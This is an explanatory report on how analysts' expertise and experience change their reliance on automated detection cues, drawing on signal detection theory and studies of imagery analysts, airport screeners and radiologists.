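# How expertise and experience change analysts' reliance on automated detections

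## What counts as expertise, experience and reliance?

Imagery analysts search pictures from satellites, drones and aircraft for objects such as vehicles, buildings and weapons, and report what they find. Software now searches many of these pictures first and draws boxes, called automated detections or cues, around shapes that resemble a target. The analyst then accepts or rejects each box. Psychologists have long studied this division of labour as "reliance on automation", mostly with baggage screeners, radiologists, pilots, cadets and students rather than imagery analysts. Here, "reader" means anyone who searches an image and decides whether a target is present.

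Suppose the software has gone over one patch of ground in search of vehicles. There are four possible outcomes.

| | A vehicle is there | No vehicle is there |
|---|---|---|
| Software draws a box | Correct mark | False mark |
| Software draws no box | Missed target | Correct all-clear |

The analyst can see which row applies and has to work out the column.

The main system of this kind in the United States armed forces is Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Its computer-vision models mark potential targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, and human analysts remain responsible for validating each one, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The software looks for things like military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to *Pentagon to Use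 Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already used Maven by March 2026. In October the Marine Corps announced that it had opened the system to all its commands, including reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, adds that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. These counts only loosely indicate how many people judge the boxes, because the platform also handles strike planning and the paperwork of sharing intelligence with allies.

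Analysts use detection software because there is too much imagery to review by hand. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites. No staff can recheck all the ground the software leaves unmarked, so most of its misses will go unnoticed. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up targeting without a loss of analytical rigour. It gives figures for the speed (about 20 people matching a targeting cell of more than 2,000) but none for how often analysts accept an incorrect detection.

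### Two errors and two causes

Automation bias means making an error by following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and describe two kinds of error it causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a rock as a truck because the detector drew a box around it. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst passes over a real truck that has no box.

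Complacency means checking a machine's output less than its reliability warrants. It is a fault in how the analyst works, and it does not always lead to a mistake. An analyst who only skims the areas the software left unmarked has been complacent, even if the software missed nothing.

Researchers disagree about how complacency and automation bias are related. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats complacency as an overlapping phenomenon that arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by the type of failure, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. Under either scheme, omission and commission errors need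 to be counted separately, because one can fall without the other. For example, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant. Those who had encountered the aid's misses in training later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

The 2010 review also found automation bias and complacency in both naive and expert participants, so expertise does not make people immune to either. Whether experts err less often than novices, or in different places, is a separate question, and answering it requires choosing measures carefully.

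### Agreement and deference

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the reader's answer matches the machine's. Compliance is the share of "target present" outputs that the reader agrees with, and all-clear acceptance is the share of all-clears that the reader agrees with. Both can mislead, because a reader who agrees with a correct mark may have seen the target for themselves.

Suppose software correctly boxes all 100 real vehicles. An expert would have found 90 without the boxes and a novice 60, but with the boxes each reports 95. Compliance is 95 per cent for both, although the boxes added five vehicles to the expert's count and 35 to the novice's. The compliance figure therefore doesn't show that the novice deferred to the software far more.

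To observe deference, an experimenter needs to know what the reader would have said alone. The direct way to find out is to ask for an answer, show the machine's output, and then let the reader change the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on this first answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people received advice from several AI systems at once, recorded answers before and after the advice and reported an "agreement fraction" and a "switch fraction" separately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same order with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who identified a target before receiving advice.

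Experiments that ask for a person's own answer before showing the machine's may understate how much people defer at work. On a Maven screen, the box is already there when the analyst looks, and it influences where they look. Someone who has already committed to an answer has searched the whole image and may also be reluctant to back down. The alternative is to give the reader comparable images with and without marks and compare the scores. This keeps the task natural, but it shows only the average effect, not which answers the machine changed.

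*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that these labels depend on how each case turned out. It proposes instead judging the strategy, so that deferring is appropriate whenever the machine can be expected to do better than the person.

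The objection matters a good deal when comparing novices with experts. Imagine a detector that is right nine times in ten, and a hard image that gives no further clue about whether the detector is right this time. Following it is a good decision for a novice who would be right seven times in ten unaided, even if the detector turns out to be wrong, and a bad decision for an expert who would be right 19 times in 20, even if it turns out to be right. Researchers who counted only errors would judge the novice more biased, when the novice may simply have better reason to defer.

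### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to say "target"

Two rates describe how well a reader does the task itself. The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the reader reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free images on which the reader reports a target, which is 100 per cent minus what medical papers call specificity. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader who reports a vehicle in every image has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

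Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, separates two things that jointly produce these rates. It assumes that each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for a target, that the amount varies from image to image along a bell curve, and that the curve for images with targets sits higher than the curve for images without. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

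d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The response criterion is the amount of evidence the reader requires before saying "target". A common formula for it is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the reader is cautious about saying "target".

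Suppose an analyst working alone reports 69 per cent of the vehicles and raises false alarms on 7 per cent of the empty images. Then d′ is 0.50 + 1.48, or about 2.0, and c is about 0.5. With a detector, the same analyst reports 84 per cent of the vehicles and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of the empty images, so d′ is 0.99 + 0.99, still about 2.0, and c is zero. The analyst separates vehicles from clutter no better than before. The hit rate has risen by 15 points only because the detector's boxes have made the analyst more willing to report a vehicle.

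When targets are rare, that shift produces many false reports. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a vehicle, the analyst would find 15 more vehicles and file about 890 more false reports. A commander might accept that trade, but it isn't an improvement in reading the images, and a study that reports only hit rates can't distinguish the two.

### Four things called experience

Studies use "experienced" for at least four properties of a person. Task skill is how well someone separates targets from non-targets without the machine. Unaided d′ is a natural measure. Tenure is time in the job. Experience with the aid is how long a person has used a particular machine and which of its successes and failures they have seen. AI knowledge is what a person knows about how AI systems generally work and fail.

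An analyst can easily have one kind of expertise or experience without another. For example, an analyst with 20 years at the desk who received the detector last week has long tenure but no experience with the aid, while a computer scientist in the first month of analyst training has AI knowledge but little task skill.

These kinds of expertise and experience also affect how analysts judge a detection in different ways. Task skill gives analysts their own evidence to weigh against the machine's. Experience with the aid teaches them where it goes wrong, though this may not help with the next aid. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that with use they learned the tool's typical errors, rechecked the error-prone findings and moved faster elsewhere, but these habits were self-reported, not measured. AI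 knowledge gives analysts general expectations, for instance that a detector trained on desert scenes may fail over snow. Tenure provides none of these directly, only chances to acquire them. A finding about tenure therefore does not carry over to skill, nor does a finding about AI courses carry over to people who have watched a detector fail.

Much of the literature measures tenure anyway, because it is the easiest property to ask about. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, grouped readers by experience (under five years, five to nine, and ten or more) and warned that many of the studies had only one reader in a group. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* used better measures. It surveyed 136 radiologists and tested years of experience, subspecialty and experience with AI tools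 as separate predictors. But it still used experience with AI tools as a proxy for the ability to use them, which treats two of the four properties as one.

Job grade can also mislead as a measure of skill, though less than detection rates alone suggest. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, junior residents working without AI found 56.9 per cent of cancers, senior residents 55.4 per cent and consultants 68.5 per cent. The senior residents had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 3.3 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for junior residents and 4 per cent for consultants. Applying the formula above to the group averages gives a d′ of roughly 1.8 for junior residents, 2.0 for senior residents and 2.2 for consultants. Skill therefore rose slightly with each grade, and the senior residents were more cautious than the juniors about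 reporting cancer. These values are rough because averaging over readers distorts d′, but they show how a difference in criterion can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

### Moderators and ceilings

A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Expertise moderates the effect of automated detections if the same marks affect experts more or less than novices, or in the opposite direction. The test is whether novices' gain from the marks differs from experts' gain.

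This invented result shows the percentage of vehicles each group finds. Both groups raise false alarms on 10 per cent of empty images, with and without marks.

| | Without marks | With marks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 72 | 22 points |
| Experts | 93 | 98 | 5 points |

Which group benefits more from the marks depends on the scale. In percentage points, the novices gained more than four times as much as the experts, but the experts began only seven points below a perfect score and could not have matched the novices' gain of 22. In d′, both groups gained the same amount, about 0.58. As a share of previous misses, the marks removed more for the experts (71 per cent) than for the novices (44 per cent).

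This is a ceiling effect, in which a limit at the top of the scale compresses the differences near it. It doesn't matter when deciding which analysts should get the software first, because 22 extra vehicles per hundred is a real advantage over five. But the percentages are poor evidence of whether experts treat the marks differently. A fair test of that needs images hard enough that experts miss many of the vehicles unaided.

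A small study from medicine shows how hard the explanations are to separate afterwards. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, two radiologists read lung-cancer images with and without an AI model. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly with the model. The one with 15 years, who had scored higher without it, did not. The reader who gained more therefore had more experience but less skill at the task. The paper suggests a ceiling effect, but notes that the two may also have differed in their trust in the model or in their confidence at first reading. Two readers are too few to decide between these explanations.

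## Why would the same detector change a novice's decisions more than an expert's?

A novice and an expert can trust a detector equally, and the novice can still change their answers more because the expert has better evidence of their own. Signal detection theory predicts how large this difference should be if both are ideal readers, meaning that each combines their own view of the image with the detector's output in the way that minimizes errors. Real readers fall short of this ideal, but it provides a standard for judging them.

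### Adding two sources of evidence

Start with a detector that gives each image a score instead of a yes or no. The theory treats the reader's own impression as a second score. Suppose that both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that images with targets score higher on average, by d′h for the human and d′a for the machine (the aid). The best rule multiplies each score by its own d′ and adds the two results. The total is then higher on target images by d′h² + d′a², and its standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the first by the second gives the discriminability of reader and machine together:

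team d′ = √(d′h² + d′a²)

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses this formula as the upper limit for two detectors that pass on all their evidence and make unrelated errors.

If a machine has a d′ of 2.0, its scores raise a novice's d′ from 1.0 to √(1 + 4), or 2.24, and an expert's from 2.5 to √(6.25 + 4), or 3.20. The novice gains 1.24 and the expert 0.70. The novice gains more because they had less evidence to start with, so the machine's evidence makes up more of their total. The difference can't be a ceiling effect, because d′ has no upper limit.

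The formula assumes that whatever misleads the machine does not also mislead the reader. That is optimistic for imagery, where a truck under camouflage netting is hard for both. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automated monitor as watching partly correlated noisy channels. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, likewise made an ideal group's performance depend on the correlation between its members' observations as well as on their individual skill. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores among images of the same kind, the standard result is:

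team d′² = (d′h² + d′a² − 2ρd′hd′a) / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.5, the novice's team d′² is (5 − 2)/0.75 = 4, so team d′ is 2.0. The expert's is (10.25 − 5)/0.75 = 7, which gives 2.65. Shared errors have cut the expert's gain from 0.70 to 0.15, while the novice still gains 1.0. The novice now adds nothing to the machine's score and would do best to copy it. At ρ = 0.8, the machine would add nothing for the expert. How much a detector helps an expert therefore depends heavily on whether the two make errors on different images. Researchers have measured this overlap in mammography, and a later section discusses it.

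### What a mark does to an ideal reader

An analyst usually sees a box or no box, and reducing a score to a yes or no discards evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a novice with a d′ of 1.0, using a yes/no machine with a d′ of 2.0, can reach only about 2.06, barely better than the machine alone. Their approximation for yes/no aids, √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3d′hd′a), gives our expert about 2.96 instead of 3.20.

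The contingent-criterion model is the usual account of how people use such cues. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) trace the model to a 1985 chapter by Robinson and Sorkin, *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection*. In this model, the reader gets the machine's answer first and then sets a response criterion that depends on it, requiring less evidence to report a target after a mark and more after an all-clear. The model assumes that the machine's answer doesn't change how well the reader can see the target.

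Suppose the detector marks 400 of 500 images that contain a vehicle and 100 of 500 that don't. Suppose also that its errors are unrelated to the reader's, and that missing a vehicle is as bad as reporting one that isn't there. The odds are then four to one that a marked image contains a vehicle, and also four to one that an unmarked image is empty. An ideal reader should accept the detector's answer unless their own evidence against it is stronger than four to one.

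To find out how often that happens, the odds have to become a position on the reader's evidence scale. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a journal article, gives the conversion:

cutoff = ln(β) / d′

Here β is the odds against a target given the machine's answer, d′ is the reader's unaided value, and zero is the midpoint between the two bell curves. After a mark, β is 1/4, so the cutoff moves down by ln(4)/d′, which is 1.39 for the novice and 0.55 for the expert. After an all-clear, the cutoff moves up by the same amount.

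Evidence from empty images centres on d′/2 below the midpoint. The share of false marks that an ideal reader accepts is therefore

Φ(1.386/d′ − d′/2)

where Φ reverses the z of the previous section and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For the novice this is Φ(1.386 − 0.5) = Φ(0.886), or 81 per cent. For the expert it is Φ(0.555 − 1.25) = Φ(−0.695), or 24 per cent. Without the detector the novice would have reported a vehicle in Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent, of those images and the expert in Φ(−1.25), or 11 per cent. The same steps give the other rows.

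| Per cent of each kind of image | Novice alone | Novice with marks | Expert alone | Expert with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks: reader reports a vehicle | 69 | 97 | 89 | 96 |
| False marks: reader reports a vehicle | 31 | 81 | 11 | 24 |
| Machine's misses: reader misses the vehicle | 31 | 81 | 11 | 24 |
| Correct all-clears: reader reports a vehicle | 31 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| All images: reader is right | 69 | 81 | 89 | 92 |

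This novice follows more than three times as many false marks as the expert, but would do no better by using the detector differently. A stricter criterion would reject more false marks but also more correct ones, which are four times as common. So a higher rate of following false marks is not in itself evidence of automation bias.

Even the ideal expert does worse with the detector than without it on images the detector gets wrong. On those 200 images, the expert makes about 49 errors instead of 21. On the other 800, the expert makes about 28 instead of 85, so the detector reduces errors overall. A researcher who tested experts only on images the detector got wrong would see errors increase and could easily attribute this to poor judgement.

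Meyer and Kuchar point out that the ideal difference between the two criteria, expressed as odds, depends only on the machine's quality. In our example, a mark multiplies the odds of a vehicle by four for everyone. It changes more of the novice's answers because the novice seldom has evidence strong enough to outweigh it. On empty images, the novice's own evidence outweighs a mark about one time in five, compared with about three times in four for the expert's.

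The independence assumption overstates how well the expert rejects false marks. If the detector marked a rock because it is shaped like a truck, the rock will look like a truck to the expert too, and an expert using the same cutoffs would accept more than 24 per cent of such marks.

The example also assumes that half the images contain a target. If only one in 100 did, the same detector's marks would be right about 4 per cent of the time. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), introducing a study of airport screeners and automated explosives detection, cites several studies in which people complied more when a larger share of alarms were right. With targets this rare and both kinds of error still equally serious, the ideal novice would reject practically every mark, while the ideal expert would accept about half of the correct ones and fewer than 1 per cent of the false ones. The expert would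 then follow more false marks than the novice. If missing a vehicle were 99 times as serious as a false report, this would offset the rarity of targets and the table would not change. How many false marks a novice should accept therefore depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

The detector's threshold also matters. Designers usually set it to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the machine alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results when the machine and a human work together. The best setting for the pair may well differ between a novice and an expert.

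### How far real people fall short

In three experiments published in 2017, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with the ideal. The participants, 113 adults recruited from Flinders University, judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. Each dot had only a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour. In some blocks of trials, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before the image appeared, and participants knew that it was right 93 per cent of the time. Without the aid, their d′ was about 2.

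The aid raised their d′ by 0.54. Ideal use of its yes/no answers would have raised it by a further 0.69, so they obtained less than half of the available gain. They would have done better if, on every image, they had followed whichever was more accurate overall, themselves or the aid (usually the aid). In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, with no measurable benefit. Redesigning the display did not help either in a later study, Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2020) reports that pairs of human collaborators combined judgements substantially more efficiently than people working with the aid.

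Two explanations fitted the 2017 data about equally well. Participants may have moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. Or they may have deferred to the aid on some share of disagreements, regardless of how strong their own evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley thought the first more plausible, because the second fitted best only if people had no common tendency to defer. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues later tested both explanations in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (2023), using a task with numeric readings at two levels of difficulty. The best fit was a mixture in which people switch at random between adjusting their criterion and deferring outright.

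Search tasks may bring out more of the second kind of behaviour. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93 per cent reliable aid. Their performance came closest to the least efficient of the models compared, in which a person defers to the aid half the time. Results were similar across three experiments that varied the timing of the aid's answer, the participants' certainty about the target and how common targets were. However, a match in overall performance doesn't prove that people were deferring at random. The 2017 participants' scores also came close to one model's prediction, but their criteria did not fit it.

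The distinction matters more for experts than for novices. Applying each strategy to the vehicle detector above gives these results:

| Strategy | Novice: all images right (%) | Novice: false marks accepted (%) | Expert: all images right (%) | Expert: false marks accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the machine | 69.1 | 31 | 89.4 | 11 |
| Move the criterion half as far as ideal | 79.2 | 58 | 91.6 | 17 |
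| Move the criterion by the ideal amount | 81.4 | 81 | 92.3 | 24 |
| Defer on a random half of disagreements | 74.6 | 65 | 84.7 | 55 |
| Copy the machine | 80.0 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 |

An expert who adjusts too little scores less than one point below the ideal. An expert who defers at random scores well below their own unaided score, because they abandon strong evidence as readily as weak. The novice gains under every strategy, including random deference. A novice who moves the criterion only half as far as the ideal novice accepts fewer false marks (58 per cent against 81) but gets more images wrong, so counting only accepted false marks would favour the worse strategy.

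### When people waste the most help

As an automated aid improves, people fail to use more of its potential benefit. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. People used the weakest aid almost ideally, mainly because the ideal was to mostly ignore it, and it did not improve their performance. The two better aids did improve performance, but people wasted much more of their potential benefit. Meyer and Kuchar draw a similar conclusion from earlier experiments, in which people gave too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones.

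*Leaving money on the table* (2026) varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Its 127 participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A hard task lowers unaided d′, and so does a lack of skill, so the result suggests that novices may be the ones who make too little use of a good detector. This inference is uncertain because someone who finds a task hard may know it, whereas a novice may not know how much they are missing. These experiments varied the aid and the task, so comparing groups of people requires other work, such as the experiment with airport screeners and students in the next section.

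Whether a reader does worse by trusting a detector too much or too little depends on whether the reader or the detector is better at the task. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations show that trusting a weak aid too much can push a person below their unaided performance, while trusting a strong one too little leaves the pair worse than the machine alone. The same detector can be better than a novice and worse than an expert. Telling all staff to be more sceptical of its marks would protect the expert but lead the novice to make fewer correct detections.

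All of this assumes that a mark leaves the reader's own perception unchanged, but two older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review give reason to doubt that. In one, people searched for a slightly longer line among 16, and a cue helped only when it pointed to the right group of lines. A box on a satellite image also points to a place, so it may help the reader search as well as make them more willing to say "target". In the other, people listened for a faint sound with a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better evidence. An expert who looks less carefully because a box is already there falls below the 2.5 on which the figure of 24 per cent depends.

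## Do novices gain more than experts from correct detections?

The most direct comparison of novices and experts comes from airport security. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz et al., 2019), certified screeners and students examined the same images with the same automated aid. The aid improved the students' performance but hardly improved the screeners', as expected from the calculations for ideal readers. But the screeners also agreed with the aid more often than the students did, which the researchers had not predicted.

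### Screeners and students with the same aid

The researchers tested 30 screeners and 31 students, then excluded one student who performed very poorly. Half of each group worked with the aid and half without it, so each of the four conditions had 15 people. The screeners' expertise came more from training and certification than from long service. None had been in the job for more than 36 months, and the average was about 16.

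Everyone judged 265 X-ray images of cabin bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife, and clicked on any weapon they found. The images were in shades of grey because students would not know what the colours in airport X-rays mean. This made the comparison fairer to the students but removed information that screeners normally have.

Participants could switch the aid between three levels at any time: no help, a red frame around the whole bag, or a red frame around the suspicious item. The aid was right on 75 per cent of images. Half of its failures were false alarms on harmless bags, and the other half were frames around a harmless item in a bag that contained a weapon. It never cleared a bag that contained a weapon. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

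| | Students alone | Students with aid | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Weapons correctly located (%) | 42 | 57 | 74 | 78 |
| "Target" messages agreed with (%) | – | 58 | – | 76 |
| All-clears accepted (%) | – | 88 | – | 96 |

The students' d′ rose by 0.34 and the screeners' by 0.04. The difference between those gains, 0.30, is the test of whether experience changed the effect of the aid, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060). Based on the published averages and spreads, with 15 people per condition, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The result was clearer for locating weapons, where students gained 15 percentage points and screeners four, a statistically significant difference (p = .009).

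A ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation because screeners working alone failed to locate a quarter of the guns and knives, even though the researchers note that these items are easy for screeners.

The values of c help explain why the screeners gained so little. In both groups c fell with the aid, which means they became more willing to report a weapon. (The paper's discussion wrongly describes this as fewer "target" responses.) The screeners' averages imply that their detections rose from about 76 to 84 per cent of weapons and their false alarms from 6 to 9 per cent of harmless bags, so they found more weapons mainly by reporting more bags. The students' detections rose from about 48 to 67 per cent and their false alarms from 11 to 15, so they became noticeably better at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones.

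Both groups could have gained much more from the aid. Its all-clears were never wrong, so a person who accepted every all-clear and otherwise ignored the aid would have cut their false alarms by about three quarters without missing any more weapons. Based on the published averages, this rule alone would have raised d′ by about 0.6 for screeners and 0.7 for students. However, nobody had told either group that the all-clears were so reliable.

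### Why the screeners agreed with the aid more often

Chavaillaz and colleagues expected the students to follow the aid more than the screeners would, but found the opposite. They suggest that experience and constant training let screeners judge the aid's reliability better. The screeners agreed with 76 per cent of its "target" messages, close to its 75 per cent reliability, and accepted 96 per cent of its all-clears, which were always right.

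The first of those matches is misleading, because 75 per cent was the aid's reliability over all images, not just its "target" messages. If 40 of 80 bags contain a weapon, the aid fails on 20 bags, with ten false alarms and ten misplaced frames. It therefore gives 50 "target" messages, of which 40 concern a bag that contains a weapon and 30 have the frame in the right place. The messages were right about presence 80 per cent of the time and about place 60 per cent. Agreeing with messages about as often as they are right is also a poor strategy. Someone who had no evidence of their own and knew that four messages in five were right should agree with all of them.

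A simpler explanation is that agreement includes answers people would have given anyway, and screeners spot more of the weapons unaided. Screeners working alone reported a weapon in about 76 per cent of the bags that had one and 6 per cent of those that did not. Without seeing the aid's messages, they would still have agreed with about 62 per cent of the "target" ones (0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 6). For students the figure is about 41 per cent. Seeing the messages therefore raised agreement by roughly 14 points among screeners and 17 among students, so if anything the students moved further towards the aid.

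The all-clears mostly fit this explanation too. Without the aid, screeners correctly passed about 94 per cent of harmless bags and students 89 per cent. With it, screeners accepted 96 per cent of the all-clears and students 88 per cent. About two thirds of that gap was therefore already present without the aid.

These estimates come from group averages and do not rule out that screeners also judged the aid better, but the direct evidence for that is thin. It is mainly a weak, statistically nonsignificant correlation between months of experience and trust among 15 screeners (r = 0.27, p = .33). Among students, trust ratings correlated with agreement (r = 0.56), but they did not among screeners, as we would expect if screeners decided mostly on what they could see.

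The agreement figures also leave out three of the 15 screeners, who kept the aid switched off throughout. No student did this. The 76 per cent figure therefore covers only screeners who chose to use the aid, and a full measure of screeners' reliance on it would have to include those three.

### Gaining on oneself and gaining on the machine

Whether the students did well with the aid depends on what "gain" means. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish "human augmentation", in which the person with the machine does better than the person alone, from "human–AI synergy", in which the pair does better than either does alone. A trainee can improve greatly with a detector and still do worse than the detector alone.

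A meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring effects in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, although people tended to improve more over their own baseline in these cases.

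Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe show the pattern well because both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one experiment and classified birds in the other. The table below compares these with the baggage experiment and *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, in which 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions. For baggage, "AI alone" is the share of weapons that the aid's closest frame correctly surrounded.

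| Per cent correct | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over own baseline | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Weapons located, students | 42 | 75 | 57 | +15 | −18 |
| Weapons located, screeners | 74 | 75 | 78 | +4 | +3 |
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69 | 81 | 80 | +11 | −1 |

The students improved most over their own baseline but still scored furthest below the aid. If they had always clicked on the item the aid framed, they would have located as many weapons as an unaided screener, though they would also have marked a harmless item at every false alarm. They achieved less than half of that possible improvement. The screeners improved little, but they scored slightly higher than both the aid and their own unaided baseline.

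An organisation choosing who should get a detector has to decide which of these gains it wants. If a person must sign off every detection, for legal reasons or because the machine can fail dangerously, the relevant gain is how much the person improves on their own unaided performance, so the software should go to trainees first. If the machine could work alone, a trainee who rejects many of its correct marks makes the result worse than the machine's own.

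Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine are also better at deciding when to trust it. This is plausible, but the hotel and bird tasks differed in difficulty, and nobody compared skilled and unskilled people on the same task. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type, but this is weak evidence about expertise because the doctors, students and online workers in it were mostly doing different tasks with different machines.

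The shortfall may also be partly due to how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most gave participants few ways to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Papers that did support learning tended to show more synergy, although the evidence for this was tentative. Novices who never find out whether they were right have little chance to discover that a machine is better than they are.

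### Medical studies that sort readers by experience

Medical researchers have often tested aided readers at several levels of experience, and most of their results agree with those of the baggage experiment. An influential early study, by Tschandl and colleagues in 2020, examined the diagnosis of skin lesions. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* reports that clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the gains varied with the clinicians' experience and with how the advice was presented. It also describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 skin cancer studies, covering 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, in which non-dermatologists gained most.

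The more recent skin-lesion study in the table above found that less competent clinicians gained more. Accuracy rose by 17 per cent among clinicians of low competency, 12 per cent among those of medium competency and 6 per cent among the most competent. Even with the AI, the average clinician did no better than the AI alone.

*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a much wider gap between generalists' and experts' gains. With AI, generalists' hit rate rose from 64.6 to 92.5 per cent and expert dermatologists' from 84.2 to 86.3 per cent. But the generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 per cent, so they made some of their extra detections because they were more willing to report cancer.

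If the fall in the generalists' specificity was in percentage points, and they started between 70 and 90 per cent, their d′ still rose by about 0.8 or 0.9. The experts' d′ rose by about 0.1, or slightly more if their specificity improved. Most of the generalists' gain therefore came from getting better at telling cancers from harmless lesions. However, all of these studies used selected images rather than the usual mix of patients.

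Studies of other kinds of image have had similar results. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained the most, mostly by missing fewer fractures. Specialists' accuracy improved less, and they more often benefited by finding subtle injuries, agreeing more with one another or, in some studies, reading faster. If a detector mainly saves experts time, measuring only accuracy will understate its benefit to them.

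*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes an experiment in which 18 readers looked for lung nodules. AI raised the hit rate of readers with under five years' experience to about the level of readers with ten or more.

Most of these figures combine cases where the machine was right with cases where it was wrong, so the overall gain is what people gain from correct outputs minus what they lose from incorrect ones. If novices also lose more from incorrect outputs, which the next section considers, their gain from correct detections alone must be larger than these totals suggest.

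### Why experience did not matter among 140 radiologists

The result was different in the largest dataset on the subject, which comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. Their answers were scored against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, a 2019 model, agreed with that standard better than 78 per cent of the participants did, so most of them would have improved by copying it. Yet access to its estimates produced no average gain, and only 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with them.

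The participants' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with those of an ideal reader and found two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, evidence from the AI that should multiply the odds of disease by four would multiply them by only about 1.4. The AI would still help a radiologist who made only this mistake, because each estimate would move in the right direction, but not far enough.

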